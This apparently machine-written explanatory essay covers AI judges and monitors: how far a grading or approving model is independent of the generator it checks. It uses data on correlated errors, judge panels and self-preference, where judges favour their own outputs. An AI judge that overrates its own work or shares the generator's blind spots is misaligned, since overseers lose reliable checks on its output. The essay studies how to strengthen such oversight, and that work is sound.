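# Evaluator Independence: Why an AI Judge Should Differ from the Model It Judges, and What It Should Be Shown

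## What an AI judge does and the ways it can depend on the generator

An AI judge is a language model that grades, approves or rejects the output of an AI model, which may be a copy of itself. Developers use judges because models now produce more answers, code and actions than people have time to review. A judge is independent of the model it checks to the extent that they don't share sources of error, such as weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data or a line of reasoning.

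*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a patch that looks plausible but is wrong. In Django, a Python framework for websites, programmers pass True or False to the `__isnull` lookup to find database records in which some field is empty or filled. An issue in the project raised the question of whether the lookup should reject every other value. A coding agent wrote a patch with the guard `self.rhs not in (True, False)` and added a test for the new behaviour. But Python treats `1 == True` as true, so the integer 1 gets past the guard and the patch fails the official test.

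Suppose a model decides whether to merge the patch into Django. The model that wrote the patch is the *generator*, and the model that decides is the *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, reviewer, critic or monitor. Many generators write step-by-step text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before the final answer. In its trace, this generator may well have argued that only True and False can pass its check. The judge and generator may belong to the same *model family*, a group of models, such as Qwen3, that share a developer and usually a base model or training data.

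A judge that merges the Django patch commits a *false acceptance*. If the patch were sound and the judge rejected it, that would be a *false rejection*. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A judge can bring either rate to zero by giving every patch the same verdict, so both rates are needed to assess it. For example, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 32 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve Django issues. Given only the patch, GPT-4.1 rejected 27% of the defective attempts and almost none of the good ones. When they also gave it an organised list of requirements and possible omissions that had not been independently checked, it rejected 91% of the defective attempts and 86% of the good ones.

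Published sources use conflicting names for these errors, so a false acceptance may be called a false positive or a false negative. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, counts a failed patch that the judge passes as a false positive. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge looks for dangerous actions, so one that gets through is a false negative.

### Where judges are at work

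The most familiar use of an AI judge is grading benchmarks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Gemini saw the prompt, the correct answer or a scoring rubric, and the model's response without its reasoning trace, and returned yes or no. Claude Fable 5.2, from a different developer, then audited the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as potentially correct or defensible. This is decent evidence that Gemini rarely marked a correct answer wrong, but the audit could not detect wrong answers that Gemini had passed because it covered only failures.

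Judges also supply the reward in training, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. For tasks with no simple automatic check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the model being trained as its own judge, so judge and generator share every weight. The model scores its own attempts against a rubric, and training improves both its answers and its judging. The argument for this set-up is that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its scoring, so the developer needs few human annotations.

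A third use is approving an agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a language model classifier allows or blocks each command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14. Anthropic argues for the change partly on the grounds that people do this job badly. In its study, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command, and 13.6% of them stopped it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

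Models now give the same sort of approval when code is merged. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a system named GreenLight that lets an AI reviewer approve code changes from the library's own maintainers (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026). *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the practice is clearly common.

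Finally, a judge used for monitoring reads a record after the fact and blocks nothing. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. By these grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison depends on how accurately the model graded the sessions.

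### Judging with and without a reference answer

Dependence between judge and generator matters most when the judge has no reference answer. When Gemini marked *Humanity's First Exam*, it had to judge whether an answer was equivalent to a reference supplied from outside, so gaps in its own knowledge of the subject did limited damage. A model judging the Django patch has no such reference. It has to work out the correct behaviour from the issue and the code, and if it overlooks that Python treats 1 and True as equal, it will pass the patch because of the same oversight that led the generator to write it.

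Judges without a reference often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models compare code with its specification and found that they often rejected correct code, a problem that was worse with more elaborate prompts. Li gave judges patches for 250 real software issues and compared their verdicts with test results they had not seen. The judges passed failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. Li's data are observational and don't show why, but a plausible guess is that better agents fail in less obvious ways.

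Some designs give the judge a reference that the generator never receives. In the training method of *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the generator answers from the question alone, while the judge also gets a source passage, a reference solution or a code repository to check against. To test what is possible, Guo and colleagues similarly showed their judges the results of the official tests. GPT-4.1, which had caught little when shown only the patches, then classified all 122 of the remaining attempts correctly. Reviewers of a new patch don't have those official tests, and the researchers found that the main obstacle was producing equally reliable checks without them.

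### What judge and generator can share

A judge is most closely tied to the generator when the two share weights. OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request (a proposed code change), and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's code generator and code reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". If that model fails to account for `1 == True` when writing code, it may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

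Two models with different weights can still share a training lineage. They may come from the same base model, or one may have learned from the other's output. For example, *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used labels from GPT-6 Astra to train Muse-Glimmer-30B to judge robot actions. Muse-Glimmer-30B therefore learned what counts as success from GPT-6 Astra.

Sharing a conversation is separate from sharing a model, because the same model can review its work in the session where it did the work or in a new one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the model writes a patch and rates it in the same response. In the second, it rates the patch in its next turn, where the patch appears as its own earlier message. In the third, it rates the patch in a new conversation, where the patch is presented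 as a user's submission. The text of the patch can be identical in the last two, so any difference in the rating comes from the presentation.

Ambiguous instructions can also lead to shared errors, because the generator and judge may both misread the issue in the same way. The Django agent's own test poses a related risk. A test written along with a patch can miss the same problems the patch does, in which case a passing result doesn't give the judge independent confirmation that the patch is correct.

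A reasoning trace can persuade a judge as well as inform it, and developers differ on what to show the judge. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's prose. For a similar approval step, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes sending the planned action with recent context.

### Song's kinds of independence

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) sorts these possibilities into four kinds of independence, each of which a review either has or lacks. It also treats restricting information as a modifier that can go with any of the four.

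| Kind | What it requires | Applied to the Django patch |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The judge has no access to the conversation that produced the output | The judge gets the patch in a new session, without the agent's working notes |
| Temporal | The judge reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds | Nobody asks the judge to look again in the session where it has already given a verdict |
| Structural | The judge is not subordinate to the generator | The judge does not work as an assistant under the coding agent whose patch it reviews |
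| Model | The judge is a different model, typically from another developer | A Gemini model reviews a patch that GPT-5.4 wrote |
| Restriction of information | The judge gets the output without the original request | The judge sees the guard but not the issue that prompted it |

The scheme is useful mainly because it separates kinds of independence that the phrase "a second opinion" treats as one. A fresh session with the same model has context independence but no model independence, while a Gemini model that reads GPT-5.4's whole session has model independence but no context independence.

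This classification is too coarse in two places. It groups weights and lineage together under model independence, so Muse-Glimmer-30B would count as independent of the model that labelled its training data, although Song warns that a different model guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. It also has no separate entry for the reasoning trace, which it treats as part of the context. If a developer pastes a trace into an otherwise fresh session, the judge hasn't seen the conversation but is still exposed to the generator's argument.

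### What the evidence has to settle

For each kind of dependence, we need to find out whether removing it reduces the judge's errors and whether doing so also takes away information the judge needs.

It is hard to establish whether errors fall, because most comparisons change several things at once. Trębacz and colleagues asked whether OpenAI's reviewer is less strict with code from its own model, and wrote that no clean direct measurement exists. As a proxy, they compared how often a review comment led the author to change the code, which was 46% of the time for pull requests written entirely by the model and 53% for those written by people. The gap might come from weaker reviews of the model's own code, but it might equally come from differences in the code or in how code authors respond to comments. Song notes a similar problem in his own experiment, where the review in a fresh session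 also lacked the original request that the review in the old session could draw on. A clean test would use the same patch throughout and change only one condition.

Withholding information from a judge can make it less accurate. A judge that sees the Django guard without the issue has to infer from the guard itself which values the lookup should refuse. Anthropic tried a classifier that saw only the agent's commands. This version let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested, because it didn't see the requests. The version that Anthropic adopted still lacks some useful information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Similarly, in OpenAI's work on code review, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms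 when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

### Independence and competence

Independence is a relation between a judge and a particular generator, while competence is how well the judge does the task, whoever wrote the output. A coin flip, for example, is completely independent of GPT-5.4 but useless as a reviewer. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a good deal of independence because it came from a different developer than the generator and, in one condition, saw only the patch. Nine of the Django attempts in that condition left out required behaviour, and Llama accepted all nine, whereas coin flips would have rejected about four or five.

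GPT-6 Astra is the opposite case. In *AgentRoboCritic* it controlled the robot and also judged whether its own actions had succeeded. It passed 19 of the 264 actions that human annotators marked as failures, about 7%, fewer than any other judge in the study. Its overall accuracy was 79.25%, against 78.25% for Claude Fable 5.2, a judge from another family. *AgentRoboCritic* presents this as evidence against *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The count alone is not enough to rule out self-preference, because it covers only the judge's own failures, and a very strict judge can still be somewhat less strict with itself than with others. The result does show that a judge with no model independence can be the best one available.

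Swapping one judge for another usually changes both how competent the judge is and how much it differs from the generator, so much of the evidence is hard to interpret. Song's strongest outside reviewer was newer than the other outside reviewers as well as different from the generator, and Song leaves open which of the two mattered. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, includes a more careful comparison. It tests what is lost when the model in training replaces GPT-5.4 as its own judge. The judge's past requests from a training run were resent, word for word, to the model in training, so that only the judge differed. The model applied a given rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but that was the only one of the judge's three jobs it did well. However, agreement with a stronger judge measures competence. It doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors as a judge are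 the same ones it makes as a generator, which are the errors a check on its work is meant to catch.

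## Why agreement between models proves little when they share errors

When a judge accepts a generator's output, the two models may agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. The verdict is the same either way, and usually nobody looks further. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled what was going wrong for students in school mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels, and more than the two human raters had agreed with each other before settling their differences. Someone who saw only the models' labels would have thought them reliable, but the models were making similar mistakes.

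### The arithmetic for two checkers

Suppose two checker models each accept or reject every claim in a list. The first checker wrongly accepts a share p₁ of the false claims, and the second a share p₂. A *false agreement* occurs when both accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the rate of false agreement among the false claims, FA, depends only on p₁, p₂ and the correlation ρ between the two checkers' errors on those claims.

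The derivation is short. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second checker. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both err, so its average is FA. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

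FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and everything after the plus sign comes from error correlation. FA can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), because two checkers can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, false agreement would be 0.5% if the errors were independent, and 5% if the first checker made all of the second's errors too.

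Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. We can improve this pair by making the errors less correlated or by making one checker more accurate.

| Pair of checkers | p₁ | p₂ | ρ | Overlap by chance | Overlap from correlation | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Less correlated errors | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
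| Second checker twice as accurate | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The two correlations are realistic because they are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models within and across families. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points, while halving one checker's error rate reduces it by 3.4 points, to 6.3%. Reaching 6.3% through diversity alone would require a correlation of about 0.15. A more accurate judge can therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

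The same numbers give the judge's false acceptance rate. Suppose the first checker is a generator that states only claims it accepts. Its wrong outputs are then the false claims it accepted, and the judge passes a share FA/p₁ of them. At the starting point this rate is 49%, so the judge would catch only about half of this generator's mistakes, even though it rejects 80% of false claims in general and would look that reliable on a benchmark. The rate falls to 41% with the less correlated judge and to 32% with the more accurate one.

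This comparison holds ρ fixed while the second checker improves. Suppose the second checker corrects only the errors it doesn't share with the first. Its error rate falls from 20% to 9.8%, which looks like the same improvement as before, but FA stays at 9.8% and the correlation rises to about 0.66. Extra accuracy helps only to the extent that it reduces the shared errors, and you can't tell from an ordinary benchmark score whether it has.

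Models can falsely agree less often because each is more accurate, even if their errors remain just as correlated. This happened when Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out true claims from the model's internal activations. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the overlap from correlation barely moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were, if anything, slightly more correlated than those of the written answers, so nearly all of the gain came from accuracy. These claims came from existing datasets, and errors may well be more correlated when one of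 the models wrote the output being judged.

### A minimum that needs no labels

Calculating FA requires knowing which claims are false, and a developer who knew that would have little need for a judge. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on shared error that anyone can compute without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two checkers that each accept both have accepted the same false claim. The floor is the fraction of pairs on which this happens.

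Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false in each pair. Both checkers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The rate of false agreement is 10%. Accepting both claims in a pair must be an error, so those 6 pairs set a floor of 6% on that rate without anyone checking which claim in each pair is true.

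In the other 4 pairs, at least one checker accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A checker that flips a pair is wrong but consistent. When both checkers flip the same pair, they give the same verdicts that two well-informed checkers would give if the other claim were true. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can therefore distinguish a shared flip from correct agreement.

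We could ask two reviewers of the Django patch to judge the claims "the guard rejects the integer 1" and "the guard lets the integer 1 through". If both have forgotten that Python treats 1 and True as equal, they will accept the first claim and reject the second. Neither has contradicted itself, so the floor counts no errors, although both have missed the bug. A model's firmly held misconceptions tend to produce consistent errors like this one.

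The share of false agreements that the floor catches depends heavily on the checker. For the models' yes-or-no answers, it was between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But many of these models lean towards answering yes, so they often accept both claims in a pair. Correcting for this lowered the range to between 30% and 78%, and for probes trained on both claims of each pair it was 5% to 77%. A floor near zero is therefore weak reassurance, because the two checkers may share few errors or may be consistent in the errors they share. The guarantee also fails if a pair is faulty and both its claims are true. The floor is still worth computing as an audit, because a high value is proof of a problem.

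### Effective votes on a panel

If one judge shares too many errors with the generator, a developer might add more judges and take a majority vote. The argument for this comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Language models can be right more often than not without erring independently.

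The *effective number of votes* measures how much this costs. The average of k independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If the errors of every pair of voters have correlation φ, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1+(k−1)φ)/k. We can then ask how many independent votes would give an average with the same variance, and the answer is:

effective votes = k / (1+(k−1)φ)

Here φ is the same kind of correlation as ρ, averaged over all pairs of judges. When φ is 0, every vote counts in full, and when φ is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. Between these values, adding judges moves the equivalent number of independent votes closer to 1/φ but never past it. When φ is 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

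*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found roughly that correlation among nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead chooses which of two explanations better connects two events. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

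On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors were independent. He measured how often each judge confused one label with another on items of low, medium and high human disagreement, simulated each judge's votes separately at those rates, and counted how often the majority was right. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Kohli repeated the simulation on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

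| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel gave no useful improvement over its best member. It was ahead by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the noise, and behind by 2.5 to 6.5 points elsewhere. This comparison somewhat understates the panel's value, because identifying the best judge requires correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's vote scored about 4.5 points higher than a randomly chosen judge would on average.

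All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who accepted every unanimous label, expecting almost no errors, would get about one in eleven wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

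### Attempts to recover the lost votes

Kohli tried several changes to the judges' instructions on the same MNLI items. Rewording the prompt gave 2.17 effective votes, reversing the order of the labels gave 2.15, and adding some randomness to the judges' answers gave 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things worse, with 1.94 effective votes and a panel accuracy of 69.2%. Each judge wrote its own reasoning, so this result doesn't show what happens when a judge reads the generator's reasoning. Kohli attributes the worse result to the judges reasoning in similar ways and so reaching the same wrong answers more often. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

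More complex ways of combining the judges' votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors were highly correlated, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

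Changing the panel's members wouldn't have helped much either. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate on MNLI. The first five judges together already supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22. Nine judges with half the correlation would still be worth only about 3.5 effective votes.

If every judge is wrong about an item, no way of combining their votes will produce the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so any scheme that selects one of the models' answers can be right at most 94.8% of the time. Some of those 17 problems may have faulty reference answers, which would cause correct answers to be marked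 wrong.

Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail. If three judges each err on half of all items and are fully independent, all three err together on one item in eight. But they could instead all err together on a quarter of items, or on none, with the same error rates and still no correlation between any two of them. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. The effective number of votes relies on the same pairwise average, so it can understate the risk that a whole panel fails together.

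Agreement is even less informative when it comes from asking one model repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, by now an old model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the entries, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. In a small follow-up, GPT and Claude models also gave the same confident wrong answers more often than chance.

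### Do ambiguous items explain the result?

One objection to Kohli's study is that many of its items have no clear right answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the 100 labels per item that Kohli used, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. For SNLI and MNLI, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one of these, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people said that this follows, and fifty said that it might or might not be true. If nine judges all choose the reading that isn't counted as correct, their shared interpretation looks like a shared error.

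Kohli tested whether ambiguous items explain the correlation between judges' errors. His simulation already allowed for items being harder when people disagree about them, and this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Using ten levels of disagreement instead of three raised the figure to 13.5%, and 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained across the datasets. He also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, though it should have survived the shuffling if ambiguity were the cause. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is more than 2.18 but far fewer than nine.

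The other datasets support the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues labelled the whole AlphaNLI development set without selecting for disagreement, and the panel was still worth only 2.48 votes on it. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest figure.

I think the objection has some merit, though. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement and only 5 in the third with the least. Ambiguity therefore explains many of these shared failures, and 72.0% probably understates how well the panel handles clear cases. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. But that kind of difficulty doesn't excuse the panel's errors, because it causes the judges to fail together.

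Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the models. The comparison favors people, because the majority of the same 100 annotators defines the correct answer, and a mistake that most of them share therefore counts as correct. The figures are good evidence that people differ from one another more than these models do in reading such sentences, but they can't show that people share fewer real errors.

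### Programs that fail together

Software provides a cleaner test because a precise specification leaves less room for interpretation, and the research on the question is much older. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they differed by too much. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

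*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and admitted only programs that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

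Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a difference of 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't blame the specification,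 which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the students had followed no rigorous development process and had tested too little. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They found no sign that the study their critics cited had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which had reached the same conclusion. They claimed only to have shown that failures were not independent for one application, and never said that voting was useless.

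A recent repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both halves of that position. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from several developers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was again a geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

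Voting still helped, but only by removing mistakes that the programs didn't share. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. One program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and its partners outvoted it on nearly all of them. No trio failed more than 419 times. But the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, because two of their members shared a fault and outvoted the third.

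Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve mostly older models. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which are the cases a reviewer most needs to catch. Asking the models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference to how often they failed together. The choice of model mattered more. Votes among programs from a single model achieved only 24% to 27% of the possible improvement.

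## Why a model tends to overrate its own outputs

A model judging its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it, and it may also favour the work because it is its own. Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty Django patch compares it with a correct one and prefers its own. It may still be missing the bug, in which case it would prefer the faulty patch no matter who wrote it. Or it may show self-preference, finding its own code more convincing than another model's, in which case it would have judged the same fault more harshly if another model had written the patch.

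### Why a win rate is not enough

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to show a judge pairs of anonymous answers, one of them its own, and record how strongly it prefers its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) did this with news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When two of these models judged the same pairs of summaries, the shares of wins they awarded themselves added up to more than 100%. The researchers took this as evidence of self-preference, since the shares from two fair judges should add up to 100%.

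But the total can exceed 100% without any self-preference. Suppose model A's summaries are better in 80% of cases, and A judges this correctly. If model B can't tell the summaries apart and picks at random, it chooses its own 50% of the time, and the total is 130%. Something similar may well have happened here, because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two options.

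A judge may also have a high win rate because its answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the win rate its answers get under a *gold judgment*, which estimates which answer is better without relying on the judge under test. The difference is called the DBG score. In an invented example, a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and chooses its own 70 times. Its DBG score is +2 points if its answers win 68 times under the gold judgment, and +15 if they win 55 times.

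Correcting against a gold judgment can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers, awarding itself 52.3% of the wins when the gold judgment gave it 54.5%. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have appeared to show mild self-preference, because Llama awarded it only 50.0%.

The score comes from a standard model of pairwise choices. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the rival's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own answer. A fair judge picks the first answer with probability σ(δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), and the biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ+b). The DBG score is the average difference over all questions:

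DBG = average of [σ(δ+b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias therefore gives a smaller score when one answer is clearly better. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the answers are equally good, but 2 points if δ = 3, where a fair judge picks the first answer 95% of the time. This makes it risky to compare scores from different pairings.

The gold judgment is a majority vote of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which may share errors. On 100 pairs of answers, people gave one model 63% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66%, but people and the gold judges picked the same winner in only 74 pairs. So the gold judges' overall win rate is more trustworthy than their verdict on any single pair.

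A bigger problem is that the DBG score counts incompetence as bias. Suppose the gold judges favour a model's answers only 8% of the time. If the model picks at random when it judges, it favours its own answers 50% of the time, so its score is 50 − 8 = +42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored 41.7, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models have less self-preference, but they may just be better judges.

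### Justified and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. They used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and short programs checked by tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task.

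In pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.2% of the time. On the other two tasks, these models were right in 81% to 89% of such cases. Most of their self-preference was therefore justified.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. These figures are compatible with the first set because the model is rarely wrong. In another invented example, a judge's own answer is the correct one on 90 of 100 problems. It chooses its own answer on all 90 of those and on 8 of the other 10. Its preference for itself is then justified in 90 of 98 cases, or 92%, even though it chose its own answer on 80% of the problems it got wrong.

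A few such errors hardly change the order when the judge ranks models on a leaderboard. They matter more when the judge checks its own answers, even if most of its choices are justified, because these are the mistakes it needs to catch.

### Comparing a model's mistakes with another model's

Even the 86% figure doesn't show that authorship matters. A model that couldn't solve a problem will often struggle to recognise the right solution, so it might back another model's wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with a control. For questions on which the judge had given the worse answer, they replaced that answer with another model's losing answer and kept the better answer the same. If the judge favours itself, it should support its own losing answer more than the substitute.

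The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the judge's average probability of voting for a losing answer, and the last column is the part that authorship might explain.

| Judge | Task | Its own losing answer | Another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
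| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | Code | 41% | 33% | +8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 34% | 41% | −8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

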